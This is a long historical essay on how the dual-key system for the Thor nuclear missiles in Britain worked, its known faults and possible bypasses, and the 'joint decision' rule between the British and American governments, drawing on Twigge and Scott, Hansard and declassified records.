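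In October 1961 the RAF raised the standard to at least 65 per cent of the force, or 39 missiles, at 15 minutes from launch. Twigge and Scott also say, in their account of the Cuban missile crisis a year later, that the same 39 missiles were normally about 30 minutes from launch, which conflicts with the new standard. They cite the August 1961 paper for the 30-minute figure. That paper predates the change, so it probably describes the older arrangement. John Boyes, writing in the Royal Air Force Historical Society's journal, also says that 39 missiles were normally 15 minutes from launch.

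### What each key did

In Twigge and Scott's account, the British key started the launch sequence and the American key armed the warhead, but "launch sequence" could mean the whole countdown or only its last part. The British key more likely started the final steps to ignition, after the crew had prepared the missile, because Stalker put the turning of the keys in the fifth phase, just before the engine started.

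The American key normally stayed in a safe, but in the press photograph of the American major, his keys hung from his neck. He may have put them there for the photographer, or practice may have varied between sites. Time described a companion picture of the lock the keys fitted, a switch on the control board of a Thor site with two positions marked "War" and "Peace". The magazine thought the pictures were meant to reassure people, although they had startled readers in London and Paris. The labels would suit either a switch that arms a warhead or one that releases a missile, so we cannot infer much about the wiring from them.

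If Twigge and Scott are right about the two functions, and the crew has completed the earlier phases, there are four possible results:

| Keys turned | Missile | Warhead |
|---|---|---|
| Both | Launches | Armed, and should explode at the target |
| British only | Launches | Unarmed, so no nuclear explosion |
| American only | Stays on the launcher | Armed, but does not leave the site |
| Neither | Stays on the launcher | Unarmed |

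Turning only the American key would have armed the warhead while the missile stayed on its launcher in the east of England. An armed warhead can explode if its fuze triggers it, so turning the key would not normally have set it off. In 1960, an accident armed one Thor without causing an explosion.

If only the British key had been turned, a missile weighing about 50 tons would have flown to the Soviet Union and delivered a warhead that could not produce a nuclear explosion, although the impact might still have scattered radioactive material. Anyone who detected the missile in flight could not have known that the warhead was unarmed. On this account, withholding the American key would have prevented a nuclear explosion but not the flight, which alone might have started a war.

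A British government would have had little reason to order such a launch, which would have invited retaliation while destroying almost nothing. The gap would have mattered more if a crew had acted without orders or the equipment had malfunctioned.

### Whether the American key also stopped the missile

Other accounts disagree about whether this gap existed. Boyes agrees with Twigge and Scott that the RAF could start the countdown but only an American officer could arm the warhead. Macmillan had described a similar division to Parliament on 1 April 1957, in a statement that the Harrington Museum quotes. He said that only British personnel could fire the rockets, and that American control of the warhead gave the United States "negative control", the power to prevent something. But he spoke about ten months before the two-key procedure appeared in a draft agreement, so his statement is poor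 evidence of how the engineers later wired the keys.

According to the museum's own account, however, a countdown begun by the RAF "would not progress to the actual launch" until the American officer had turned his key to arm the warhead. If so, turning the British key alone would not have launched the missile, and the second row of the table would be wrong.

Burch supports the museum on this point. He remembers that the American officer was there "ostensibly to prevent any unilateral launch of a missile". He also recalls that American experts altered the countdown circuits after one of his crews had shown how to launch without American participation. If the American key was meant only to arm the warhead, the experts would have had no obvious reason to change those circuits. The Defense Department likewise told Congress that its custodian controlled the launch itself, though it had an interest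 in making American control sound as strong as possible.

Burch was writing from memory, and by "launch" he may have meant the launch of an armed missile. Still, his story suggests a way to reconcile the accounts. The American key may have armed the warhead and also been meant to control the launch, but early circuits may not have reliably prevented a launch without that key. Twigge and Scott would then have described only one of the key's two functions. Confirming this guess would require the wiring diagrams.

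Britain had the same veto in every account, because no missile was supposed to be launched without the British key. The accounts differ on whether the United States could also stop Britain from launching a missile that Britain owned.

### The two-person rule

American missile crews also used two keys, but theirs were meant to stop one person from launching alone. The National Park Service describes the procedure at Delta One, a control centre for Minuteman, an intercontinental missile based in the United States. Two officers would hear a coded message over a loudspeaker, verify it, unlock a small red safe, take out two keys and insert them in separate consoles. They had to turn the keys together, and the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Launching Missiles* explains that the locks were 12 feet apart so that one person could not turn both. Officers at another control centre or in an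 airborne command post also had to agree before the missiles would launch.

This is the two-person rule, which protects a government against a single member of its own forces who is mad, mistaken or disloyal. Both officers serve the same President, and an officer who refuses to turn the key on a valid order is disobeying.

The two officers who held the keys at a Thor site took orders from separate governments, and one could receive a launch order while the other did not. An officer who withheld his key might therefore be doing what his government wanted. Like the two-person rule, the dual key stopped any one man from firing an armed missile by himself, but it also let each government block a launch that the other wanted.

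Twigge and Scott note that only one American serviceman took part in the launch procedure. If he turned his key without an order, no second American had to agree, and the British officer was the remaining safeguard.

The RAF did not apply a two-person rule of this kind to its own bombers. NZPA's *R.A.F. Safety System Is Simple*, a 1964 press report from the bomber base at Waddington, said that the American system of matching keys and "radio locks" had no place in the RAF. A simple mechanical device guarded against a captain releasing his hydrogen bomb by accident. Thor had a second key because the RAF shared the weapon with the Americans.

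### Permissive action links

A permissive action link is a coded lock built into a nuclear weapon to prevent anyone from arming it without a code from higher authority. The United States never fitted these locks to Thor, according to Twigge and Scott.

Thor's launch orders were also in code, so its dual-key system is easy to confuse with a permissive action link. The authentication officer learned from the code in a Thor order whether he was allowed to turn his key, but the key would work without it. With a permissive action link, the people at the site cannot arm the warhead by the normal means until the code arrives and is entered into the weapon itself. The American government had already given its Thor officer the means to arm the warhead, and it relied on him not to use them without an order.

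## Whether either key could be bypassed

The British key was much harder to bypass than the American one. In the simplest account of the dual key, the two governments were equals, because either could stop an armed launch by having its officer withhold his key. That would be true only if a missile with an armed warhead could not be launched until both keys had been turned. Each government would also have had to keep its key out of the other's reach, with no risk that the other would replace its officer or force him to act.

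The American key became more important in 1960, when the warheads were moved from American stores onto the missiles. Before then, an RAF crew that got past the American lock would have had no warhead to arm. Afterwards, the lock and the officer who held its key were the main physical barriers to a British launch of an armed missile.

### Faults in the American lock

In 1960 an RAF launch control officer accidentally armed a Thor by leaning on the keyway for the American key, which was supposed to be the only means of arming the warhead. Colin Burch, the former squadron commander at Harrington, described the incident in a letter to Twigge and Scott. Staff from Douglas, the company that built the missile, and from the US Air Force immediately began correcting the fault in every Thor, while both governments played down the incident. The accident is hard to reconcile with the official test of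 custody, under which nobody should have been able to get at an American weapon without an act of force.

The change to the countdown circuits that Burch recalled in his memoir may have followed the same episode or dealt with a separate fault.

In 1962, an RAF technician found another defect. According to Hansard's *Cruise missiles*, a record of a Commons speech in April 1983, he was servicing an inert missile when he discovered that a British key turned the American lock. A check of the other missiles found one more American lock with the same defect, and technicians then changed all the locks. The work on every missile after the 1960 accident had evidently not fixed this. For an unknown time, the RAF officers at two launchers had been carrying keys that fitted both locks, though there is no sign that they knew it.

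The speaker added that the keys were only one part of a long procedure whose early stages needed an RAF technician at the launcher. This would have hindered an officer acting alone in the control trailer, but not an RAF crew acting together, because the technician was British too.

These details emerged in 1983, when the United States was about to base cruise missiles in Britain without a British key, and David Owen, a former Foreign Secretary, wanted a dual key for them. In February he wrote to the Prime Minister, Margaret Thatcher, about an alleged incident with Thor. Thatcher (1983) replied that nothing immediately available confirmed it, and promised a detailed investigation. After the Ministry of Defence inquired, Thatcher (1983) conceded in a letter of 31 March that there had been "some mechanical faults" in Thor's control system, but maintained that "the essential principle of two-man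 operation was preserved".

That assurance may not cover the American veto, because two RAF men could have satisfied a two-man rule without an American. Thatcher may have meant that one of the two still had to be American, but that is hard to accept for the two launchers where a British key turned the American lock. She was also defending her decision not to ask for a key to the cruise missiles, and worried that people would inflate and exploit the incident. Owen had the opposite interest. Still, the faults are among the better-supported facts about Thor's locks, because Thatcher admitted them even though she wanted to play the story down.

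Britain received a more alarming warning in September 1962, in connection with the Minister of Defence's visit to the United States. Twigge and Scott quote a British file recording that many American missiles could once have launched simultaneously through "a particular combination of accidents". The quoted words do not name Thor and could refer to missiles based in the United States. They also describe a danger that had passed. If they did apply to Thor, an accidental launch would have bypassed both the British and the American veto.

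### "A game we all played"

Some launch officers looked for ways around the dual key. George Stalker, whose account of the countdown appears above, told Twigge and Scott that devising them was "a game we all played". Twigge and Scott judge the purpose constructive rather than sinister. This is plausible, because men who spent long shifts beside a safety device would naturally wonder how to defeat it, and the Americans could repair only the weaknesses they knew about. But it also meant that some RAF crews had thought about how to bypass the dual key before any crisis began.

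Duke's 1985 Oxford thesis, *United States Defence Bases in the United Kingdom*, contains a more specific story. It recounts a letter that a retired RAF officer sent to *The Times* in the 1970s about a simulated Thor launch he had watched. According to the letter, the American officer had not arrived with his key as zero hour approached, so an RAF officer worked the American lock with a hand tool and the exercise went ahead. Duke thought that such reports cast doubt on the safeguard. Twigge and Scott cite his later book for speculation about whether the British could have overridden the American veto in an extreme emergency.

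Overriding the American lock in an emergency would not necessarily have meant defying Washington. If both governments had ordered a launch and the American officer was dead or had failed to arrive, an RAF crew that worked his lock would have been carrying out the joint decision, though not in the way the two governments had arranged. The officer in Duke's story was in roughly that position, since he only wanted to finish the exercise. Arming a real warhead while an American officer in the trailer refused to turn his key would have been very different, and neither Stalker nor Duke describes a crew rehearsing it. Even so, a crew able to work the lock in the American's absence could also have worked it after he refused.

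The American officer would have struggled to resist. He was the only American in the launch procedure and worked at a British station among a British crew. Lord Belstead, speaking for the government (Hansard, 1983), said that Britain had owned and manned the Thor system and borne its cost, with the "small exception" of the American force that looked after the warheads. That force could have sent help or raised the alarm but could not have run the site.

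How easily the American officer's key could be stolen depended partly on where he kept it. He usually kept it in a safe, but Twigge and Scott learned from Stalker that during the Cuban missile crisis the American officers wore their keys around their necks, as the RAF officers did. A key worn that way was quicker to use than one in a safe but easier to steal, because an RAF crew could have taken it from the officer by force.

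Thor's warhead had no permissive action link, a coded lock that could have stopped a crew that got past the American lock and the officer in charge of it. Twigge and Scott do not quite rule out that an RAF crew could have got past both in a crisis.

### Why the British veto was stronger

Twigge and Scott find it "virtually inconceivable" that the Americans could have overridden the British veto, because only one American took part in a launch. Even with the British key, he would have needed RAF personnel to carry out the countdown. He might have threatened the launch control officer into turning his key, but he would also have had to control the technicians outside. The RAF crew could stop the countdown by stopping work, so the British veto did not depend on the lock.

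It was also far easier to stop a Thor than to launch one. Duke quotes testimony from Senator Stuart Symington, who had asked to see a countdown at the first Thor squadron in Britain. The demonstration failed, and it failed again when he came back an hour or so later. Symington complained that it was hard to fire a missile if you could not pull the shed off it. He also remarked that the road was so close that someone could throw a bomb from a passing car. The officer showing him round replied that a bomb would not be necessary, because any decent shot with a .22 rifle could destroy the missiles from the road.

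Symington wanted to show that Thor was vulnerable to the Soviet Union and its agents, but his evidence also bears on the veto. British forces surrounded the missiles, which were so fragile that Britain had many ways to prevent their use. The Americans could also have damaged a missile as a last resort, but to stop an unauthorised British launch that way, they would have had to get past the RAF crew. The British would have faced no such obstacle in stopping an American launch.

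Twigge and Scott's judgement fits the established force better than it fits the force's first months. In the spring of 1959 the RAF still needed American personnel and contractors to help launch Thor, so an American attempt to launch without British consent would have been less far-fetched then, although the RAF was already helping to run the missiles and the sites were in Britain. As the RAF learned to operate the missiles, the British veto became stronger and the American officer more isolated.

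### How likely a bypass was

Much of the evidence about the American key comes from letters a few retired officers wrote long after the missiles had gone. Burch and Stalker knew the equipment firsthand, but they served with particular squadrons, and early missiles may have differed from later ones. The officer who wrote to *The Times* was an observer, and Duke does not say whether anyone confirmed his story. The 1983 inquiry gives some official support to the claims of mechanical faults, but none to the idea that an RAF crew ever meant to exploit them.

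Twigge and Scott say there is no suggestion that any crew contemplated arming a missile without the Americans. They also say the problems with accidental launch had apparently been solved by the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962. They don't discuss the lock that a British key could turn. The Commons speaker gave only the year of its discovery, 1962, so technicians may not have changed every lock before October.

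A crew could have bypassed the American key, but this was improbable, particularly after the repairs, because it required several things that were each possible but unlikely to happen together. A crew acting without orders would have needed either the American's key or a missile with a fault it knew how to use. Everyone whose help it needed would have had to agree, or at least not realise what was happening. It would also have had to stop the American officer before he could raise the alarm.

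A British government that wanted to launch alone could have supplied the orders and discipline that such a crew lacked, but it would have had little reason to choose Thor. By the early 1960s the RAF had bombers carrying British bombs, which needed no American key. The government could have used them without overpowering American officers at twenty sites or breaking the 1958 agreement. Britain's own weapons probably did more than the American lock to make a seizure of Thor unlikely.

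The United States, however, needed more than a low chance of a bypass. American officials had told Congress that American custodians controlled the warheads, and they were making similar arrangements with countries whose governments and armies they trusted less than Britain's. A control that depended on an ally's good behaviour would give less assurance in those countries.

### The coded lock

Members of Congress began looking for a technical answer in 1960. Ramey, on the staff of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, wrote that "fictions" about custody had grown up between the Atomic Energy Commission and the Defense Department, and asked whether officials were now applying them to foreign countries as well. At a later committee hearing, Chet Holifield told General Lyman Lemnitzer that the committee's interest in "permissive links", an early name for permissive action links, dated from 1960.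 The committee had asked consultants Harold Agnew and John Foster to study their possible use. After inspecting NATO bases at the end of 1960, Holifield's subcommittee recommended electronic devices to the President as a way to improve custody.

A coded lock was attractive because an ally could have an American warhead on its missile and still be unable to use it.

In May 1962 Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, reviewed the available equipment in a memorandum attached to the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962). He listed four things that such a lock might be meant to do, in order of increasing technical difficulty:

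1. Protect a weapon against one mentally disturbed individual.
2. Meet the legal and political requirements of American control.
3. Prevent unauthorised use by American or allied forces during high tension or combat.
4. Make a weapon useless to an organised group or foreign government that had seized it by force.

Wiesner thought existing measures gave some protection against a disturbed individual, and that the new locks would probably make it decisive. He also expected the locks to deter unauthorised use by the forces holding the weapons. But he did not think they could fully protect a weapon that a foreign government had seized. That would require a mechanism, not yet developed, to make the weapon destroy itself if someone tried to bypass the lock. He left the legal requirements outside his review.

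The protection also depended on who held the code. Wiesner noted that any level of command could hold it, including the American custodian beside the weapon. Giving it to the custodian would keep the weapon as ready as before, but he would again be one American among an allied crew that could threaten him. If a distant headquarters held the code, the crew would gain nothing by threatening him, but the weapon would be useless if the code failed to arrive.

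On 6 June 1962 Kennedy chose the widest of Wiesner's five options and committed the United States to buying the devices for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands. The order covered weapons for both American and allied forces, so allied possession was not his only concern. The narrowest option would have begun with the Jupiter missiles in Italy and Turkey and with allied aircraft on alert. That October, according to Twigge and Scott, Kennedy and senior officials still feared unauthorised use of the Jupiters in Turkey.

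Thor never received the locks, probably because it left service too soon. Wiesner's memorandum estimated that the narrowest option to include British weapon systems based in Britain would take until December 1963, and that the option Kennedy chose would take until August 1964. The last Thors left their stations in August 1963. According to a list of documents in The President and the Bomb's *Document Library*, the lock project received the highest national priority only on 22 March 1963. The RAF had already begun withdrawing the missiles by then. Thor was also outside NATO's command, so Kennedy's order may not have applied to it. Neither the order nor Wiesner's memorandum mentions Thor, so these reasons are inferences from the dates and the wording.

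A coded lock would have helped only the United States. If the code had been held at a distant headquarters, an RAF crew that bypassed the American key would still have had an unarmed warhead. The lock would have given Britain no new power to stop a launch, but Britain already had the crew, the site and the missile.

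## What "joint decision" required of the two leaders

The 1958 agreement sets out the rule for launching Thor in two sentences, in paragraph 7 of the memorandum that the UK Government published. A launch would be "a matter for joint decision by the two Governments". They would take into account "the circumstances at the time" and their undertaking in Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty, which treats an armed attack on one ally as an attack on all.

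"Joint decision" required the consent of both governments, not just consultation, because a decision is not joint if one government merely tells the other what it is about to do. The sentence does not specify who would speak for each government, how they would reach each other, or what would happen if one of them could not answer.

The rule also applied only to launching. The American draft had covered "operational use of the missiles", which could be read to include raising their readiness or starting a countdown. Macmillan's version, which Twigge and Scott print beside the American one, replaced this with "the decision to launch". He may have meant nothing by the change, but it left Britain free to ready the missiles without asking Washington.

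The phrase about circumstances was older than Thor. In January 1952 the two governments announced that the use of American bases in Britain would be a matter for joint decision in the light of the circumstances at the time. The National Security Archive (2005), a research institute in Washington that publishes declassified documents, calls this an escape clause, presumably because a President could claim that circumstances had left no time for a joint decision. Paragraph 7 is harder to read that way, because the phrase now stands in a separate sentence about how the governments will make "any such joint decision", which seems to imply that they will make one. On this reading, the circumstances affect only whether a government consents. The phrase made clear that neither government had promised its consent in advance, but it gave neither a new right or duty.

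Article 5 gave each government a reason to agree to a launch. At a meeting in Ankara, the Americans told the British Foreign Secretary, Selwyn Lloyd, that they would not deploy the missiles without a reference to it. Their draft named no other consideration. Macmillan's wording put the circumstances first and weakened the reference to "having regard to" Article 5. A government that blocked a launch after a Soviet attack on an ally would still have had to explain how its refusal fitted the treaty, but it could have answered that Article 5 leaves each ally to take whatever action it thinks necessary.

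### Sandys and his critics

On 24 February 1958, two days after the exchange of notes, Duncan Sandys assured the Commons that nobody would launch the missiles "except by a joint positive decision of both Governments" (Hansard, 1958). The word "positive" does not appear in the agreement, but it was a useful addition because it ruled out treating a government's silence as consent. George Chetwynd, a Labour member, asked whether the decision would be political or military. Sandys replied that it would require both governments, "and I stress 'Governments', not military commanders".

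George Brown, who spoke for Labour on defence, asked what the procedure for a joint decision would be. Sandys promised "special arrangements" for rapid consultation but would not give details. He probably had few to give, since Macmillan did not ask Eisenhower for talks on the procedure until 24 April, two months later. Sandys also said that the governments would decide as they did under the "Attlee-Truman Agreement", and when a member asked what that was, he repeated his assurance. He presumably meant the understanding on American bomber bases, which used the same formula but gave Britain no key.

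Frank Beswick, another Labour member, doubted that British crews meant British control. He suggested that Britain was supplying labour and money for purposes that only the American authorities could decide. He overstated the case, because Britain could refuse a launch, but he was right that it could not order one. Sandys replied only that the missiles would be a valuable addition to the Western deterrent. Three days later George Ward, the Secretary of State for Air, came closer to conceding the point when he told the House, "We have never pretended that these rockets are an element of independent British power" (Hansard, 1958).

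The Labour leader, Hugh Gaitskell, had demanded "an effective veto" over the missile bases. In the defence debate on 26 February, Sandys answered that the RAF would man the missiles, so they could not be launched without British consent (Hansard, 1958). This was his best reply because it relied on the crews rather than the wording of the agreement, and the crews turned out to be the main strength of the British veto.

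Reginald Paget, the Labour member for Northampton, then said he could see the reality of a joint agreement if the West started a nuclear war, but asked why ministers thought there would be a British government left to carry it out if the other side started one. Sandys replied that if none of them was there, "we shall not have this problem to grapple with". Sydney Silverman protested that the question was very relevant, but Sandys moved on. His joke did not address a real military difficulty. If Thor needed the consent of a surviving British government, the Soviet Union might hope to disable the whole force by destroying London.

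The argument resumed in January 1959, when the missiles were already arriving. Brown asked how ministers could be sure that they would never launch a missile and then regret it, unless they meant to wait until Britain had been hit. Ward answered that a launch required a joint decision by the Prime Minister and the President, who would take it "only if the facts were indisputably clear" (Hansard, 1959). Frank Allaun objected that there would not be time "even for the Cabinet to jump into their taxis", and thought that a military commander on the spot would have to decide. Ward returned to the Attlee-Truman comparison. When Brown asked for a flat assurance that the final word would always be British, Ward would say only that both the deterrent and the decision were joint, although he could truthfully have said that Britain could always refuse a launch.

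### The Murphy–Dean report

Ward's mention of the Prime Minister and the President was more specific than anything in paragraph 7. It matched a secret report that the two governments had completed seven months earlier. Eisenhower had accepted Macmillan's proposal for talks within a week, on condition that they take place on "a most secret basis". The Americans worried that other NATO allies would ask for similar arrangements. Robert Murphy of the State Department and Sir Patrick Dean, the chairman of Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, led the talks and signed the report on 7 June 1958.

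*A matter of joint decision* (Jones, 2024) traces the agreement to the British government's need to draw up its own first procedures for nuclear retaliation. It also shows that Parliament had pressed the government to reach an agreement with the Americans on consultation. The questions to Sandys therefore seem to have had some effect, although MPs could not see the result. An American official who briefed Murphy suggested that the British were also motivated by fear that the United States might fail to come to their defence in time, or might draw them into a war by its own actions. A veto would help only with the second fear, because preventing a delayed defence required a way for the two governments to agree quickly to act.

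Murphy and Dean's *Report to the President and the Prime Minister* (US and UK Governments, 1958) covered three forces based in Britain: RAF medium bombers carrying American nuclear weapons, the future Thor force, and SAC's units. American censors cut part of the description of the bombers before releasing the report, but Jones describes the agreement as applying to British forces equipped with American warheads. The agreement did not cover British bombers carrying British bombs or American forces in other countries. The United States kept the right to move its aircraft out of Britain, and could then have used them without asking the British government. It could not do the same with Thor, because the 1958 agreement allowed the missiles to be based only in the United Kingdom.

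The list of forces shows the limits of British nuclear independence. On 14 May 1958, the British Embassy in Washington gave the Americans a note, *Launching of Nuclear Reprisal*, which described the medium bomber force as under the "sole control" of the British government. Less than four weeks later, Dean signed a report that required both governments to agree before bombers with American weapons, a planned half of the V-bomber force, could attack. Jones argues that the agreement was highly significant for what it revealed about Britain's "purported" independence. Britain could act alone only with the bombs it had made itself. It protected that freedom in February 1961, when President Kennedy renewed the understandings and accepted a British amendment stating that joint decision did not apply to bombers with British weapons.

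Murphy and Dean set out procedures for two kinds of warning. Strategic warning meant intelligence that an enemy intended to attack, received early enough to deploy forces and bring them to readiness. Tactical warning meant radar or other positive evidence that an attack was imminent or had begun. In both cases the Prime Minister and the President would "speak personally with each other" to reach the joint decision. Each leader would then authorise his own military chiefs to carry out the war plans.

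The censors also removed most of the British procedure, but the embassy's note contains an earlier version of it. If intelligence suggested that the Soviet Union was likely to attack, the full Cabinet would meet with the Chiefs of Staff. After a radar warning, only certain designated ministers and the Chiefs of Staff would go to the Prime Minister. Allaun's remark about the taxis was therefore apt, since the British proposal left out most of the Cabinet when time was short. He was less accurate about the commander on the spot. British officials believed that NATO's supreme commander could use American forces to repel an attack on them, but Thor was not under his command.

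British officials had also accepted a distinction close to Paget's. In *Launching of Nuclear Reprisal* they assumed that if the West chose to use strategic nuclear weapons first, there would be time for ordinary consultation between governments. They wanted a special procedure for when the Soviet Union had attacked or was believed to be about to. They expected the main threat to come from bombers, and thought radar might allow as little as forty minutes for a decision. Once ballistic missiles became the main threat, they wrote, "different arrangements will of course be needed".

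### The decision against the clock

Missiles left far less time than bombers. *SAC's Kissing Cousins*, a 1964 article in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reported that the warning system was expected to give Britain at least four to eight minutes' notice of an attack, and perhaps as much as fifteen. Thor had left service the year before, and Britain probably had no more warning than that while the missiles were deployed.

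A Thor at normal readiness needed about 15 minutes to launch, or less if its crew was already holding the countdown at T-8 or T-2. The table subtracts the remaining countdown from the warning time. The result is the longest the leaders could have taken to agree if the crew waited for their decision and the missile was to launch before the attack landed.

| Missile's state when the warning came | 40 minutes' warning | 15 minutes' warning | 8 minutes' warning | 4 minutes' warning |
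|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes from launch | 25 minutes | 0 minutes | Too late | Too late |
| Holding at T-8 | 32 minutes | 7 minutes | 0 minutes | Too late |
| Holding at T-2 | 38 minutes | 13 minutes | 6 minutes | 2 minutes |

The first column describes the bomber attack that the embassy had in mind in May 1958. A Prime Minister with 25 minutes could have met his advisers, telephoned Washington and still launched missiles from normal readiness. With eight minutes' warning of a missile attack, missiles at normal readiness would still have been on their launchers when the attack hit, even if the two leaders had agreed at once.

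The leaders could not have used all of the time in the table for talking, because several other steps had to take place before the officers could turn their keys:

1. The radar warning reaches the military headquarters.
2. Officials find the Prime Minister and the President and tell them what is happening.
3. The two leaders speak and agree.
4. The Prime Minister authorises the chairman of the Chiefs of Staff Committee to act, and the President authorises the Joint Chiefs of Staff.
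5. The British and American orders travel to the launch sites by their separate routes.
6. At each site, the two officers check their codes.

Suppose the first two steps took three minutes and the last three took another three. These times are invented for illustration, and finding a sleeping President might well have taken longer. With 15 minutes' warning and the missile at T-8, the leaders would have had one minute to decide whether to start or join a nuclear exchange. With the missile at T-2, they would have had seven. With eight minutes' warning, they would have had no time to decide, even with the missile at T-2.

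Crews could recover some of this time by starting the countdown before the leaders had decided, since the launch codes were needed only in its last phase. With 15 minutes' warning, a crew that began at once would reach T-8 after seven minutes, which the leaders could have used to talk. But somebody would have had to tell the crews to start without waiting for the leaders, and with only eight minutes' warning, even an immediate start would have been too late for a missile at normal readiness.

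The procedures still did not solve this problem when the first Thors became operational in June 1959. A month earlier, the two governments had drafted an addendum to the Murphy–Dean report, but it dealt with tactical bombers assigned to NATO. Twigge and Scott record that the Air Ministry, in its August letter to Sir Kenneth Cross about holding the countdown, wrote that it was urgently considering how to bring "the political machinery into line with the readiness of the weapon". The phrase suggests that the ministry thought the politicians had to match the missile's speed.

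The plan to hold missiles at T-8 or T-2 once the V-bombers took off would have moved a missile from the top row of the table to one of the lower rows before the leaders had to decide. This would have helped if the bombers had already taken off in response to intelligence or early radar warning, but much less if the first sign of war was a missile attack a few minutes away.

The ministry also described sending the bombers on and committing Thor as "one and the same decision". That may have been true for the British government alone, but the Prime Minister needed the President's agreement to launch Thor, while he could send on bombers carrying British bombs by himself. If the two leaders could not agree in time, the bombers would go without the missiles.

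### If one leader could not be reached

The released parts of the Murphy–Dean report name no deputy for either leader, though the censored British paragraphs may have named deputies for the Prime Minister. If a leader had no deputy and could not be reached, there could be no "joint positive decision", just as if he had refused, and at most one officer at each site could properly turn his key.

Britain stood to lose a larger share of its nuclear force than the United States did. If the Prime Minister had been unavailable, the United States could not have used 60 missiles out of a far larger force. If the President had been unavailable, Britain could not have used Thor or the bombers that depended on American bombs, although it could still have used its own bombs.

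Commanders could do much before the leaders spoke, especially with bombers. Under the procedure the British Embassy suggested, the Chief of the Air Staff could order the RAF's bombers into the air under positive control if he thought they might otherwise be attacked on the ground. The American annex to the Murphy–Dean report gave the head of SAC a similar power over his alert force. These powers were tolerable because aircraft could turn back. A commander could not send a Thor part of the way, so he could only prepare it in advance.

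In September 1959 William Warbey, a Labour member, asked how far British commanders could bring Thor to 15 minutes' readiness without instructions from the two governments. Sandys replied that the question seemed to rest on a misunderstanding and that he had nothing useful to add (Hansard, 1959). Commanders probably needed no joint instructions for this, because paragraph 7 covered only the launch. Cross raised his force's readiness during the Cuban missile crisis, and Scott, in *Bomber Command and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, judges that he acted within his authority.

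It is harder to establish whether commanders could also order a launch. Twigge and Scott write that the head of Bomber Command held delegated authority to attack the Soviet Union under certain conditions. Eisenhower and his successors also gave some American commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons in an emergency. An agreement with Canada required high-level Canadian approval before the US Air Force could fire nuclear air defence missiles over Canadian territory, but according to the National Security Archive, the advance permissions made that agreement largely meaningless in a crisis.

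Thor was better protected than the Canadian arrangement because one country's delegation was not enough to launch the missiles. If Cross had used his authority after London was destroyed, he could have sent only the British order, and an American commander with advance permission could have sent only the American one. It is unclear whether either delegation extended to Thor. If both did, two commanders could have sent valid orders to the launch sites without the two leaders having spoken to each other, despite Sandys's assurance to the Commons that the decision belonged to governments and not to military commanders.

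### Blocked launches and automatic consent

Short warning could leave the two leaders too little time to agree, in which case there would be no launch. They might fail to reach each other, or still be talking when the attack landed. Each government would keep its right to refuse, but the missiles would probably be lost. This outcome is fairly safe if the warning is false, but it weakens deterrence, because an enemy who knows that two leaders must talk can try to strike before they finish.

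If the leaders had time to say yes but too little time to deliberate, the launch would go ahead. Each leader would formally have consented after a minute or two on the telephone, with little chance to check what the radar operators had reported or to find a reason to use the veto. Macmillan had reworded paragraph 7 so that nobody would think an attack on an ally would fire the missiles automatically. A short enough warning could have made the launch almost automatic anyway, because the leaders would have had no time to weigh "the circumstances at the time" and would have had only Article 5 and a prepared war plan to guide them.

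Measures against one of these failures could make the other worse. If the two leaders had promised to launch as soon as radar confirmed an attack, they would have been less likely to run out of time to agree, but they would have had even less to decide. Conversely, Ward's condition that the facts be "indisputably clear" would have protected Britain from launching on a false alarm, but in a missile attack the facts might have become indisputable only when the first warheads landed, and by then there might have been no Thors to launch. Brown had pressed Ward on this point. Holding missiles at T-2 would have eased both problems by giving the leaders more time, but the RAF could keep no more than a quarter of the force in that state.

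The leaders would have had the most time to talk under strategic warning. The Joint Intelligence Committee expected 24 hours of it, which would have been enough for several conversations between London and Washington. But they would have had evidence only of Soviet intentions, and a launch on that evidence would have been a first strike. The National Security Archive notes a long debate over whether any such warning could be certain enough to justify one. Once an attack was under way, the evidence would have been better, but the leaders might have had only minutes to discuss it.

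## Joint decision without a second key

American bombers had operated from British bases under a rule of "joint decision" for six years before the Thor agreement repeated the phrase. Britain had no key to those bombers, or to the American submarines and cruise missiles that came later. It relied on promises, which the two governments sometimes understood differently.

### Truman's word

Britain had once held a stronger promise under the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill agreed that neither country would use the atomic bomb without the other's consent. In *United Kingdom*, a paper on British nuclear command, the retired rear admiral Gower (2019) writes that the attacks on Hiroshima and Nagasaki required the British Prime Minister's approval under this agreement. The consent clause disturbed influential senators, and American negotiators made its removal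 a main aim of talks that began at the end of 1947. The clause was gone by January 1948, less than five years after the agreement.

On 30 November 1950, with Chinese troops fighting Western forces in Korea, President Harry Truman told reporters that there had always been "active consideration" of using the atomic bomb there. The British Prime Minister, Clement Attlee, flew to Washington. His Chiefs of Staff already wanted a say in American nuclear operations, because the US Air Force had begun delivering bomb casings, without their nuclear cores, to British bases.

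On 7 December Truman told Attlee that the two countries had always been partners on the bomb and that he would not consider using it without consulting Britain. Attlee asked whether they should put this in writing. Truman said no, because if a man's word was no good it "wasn't made any better by writing it down", and Attlee thanked him. Jessup, an American diplomat, recorded the exchange in his *Memorandum for the Record by the Ambassador at Large*, which he marked as the only copy, for the Secretary of State's office. The National Security Archive adds that Truman made an exception for an attack on the United States, but Jessup's short note does not include it.

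The American position paper for the talks had recommended against any commitment that restricted American action. The next day Truman's advisers drafted a communiqué that promised only to keep the Prime Minister informed of developments that might change the situation. Attlee accepted it. When officials later compared minutes, the Americans found that the British had recorded Truman's original assurance. They argued that the British should delete the passage because the President had since corrected himself. The British deleted it from the copy they gave the Americans but kept it in their own, so the two governments had different records of what Truman had promised.

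Attlee told the Commons that he was "completely satisfied" by his talk with Truman and that they had no difference of opinion (Hansard, 1950). He had also asked for Canada to be consulted. University of Toronto Libraries' *13 December 1950* describes how a dispute over the meanings of "inform" and "consult" drew in the Canadians. In January 1951 a Canadian official advised his Prime Minister that American law prevented a commitment to consult any government, although the President would keep Canada informed.

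### The bomber bases

The bases were easier to agree on because they were on British soil. In September 1951 the British ambassador, Sir Oliver Franks, met American officials to discuss whether the United States needed British agreement to operate from the bases, and whether it would consult Britain before going to war at all. He admitted that nobody could find a written agreement on the first question, only a record of a conversation between an American ambassador and Ernest Bevin, the former Foreign Secretary.

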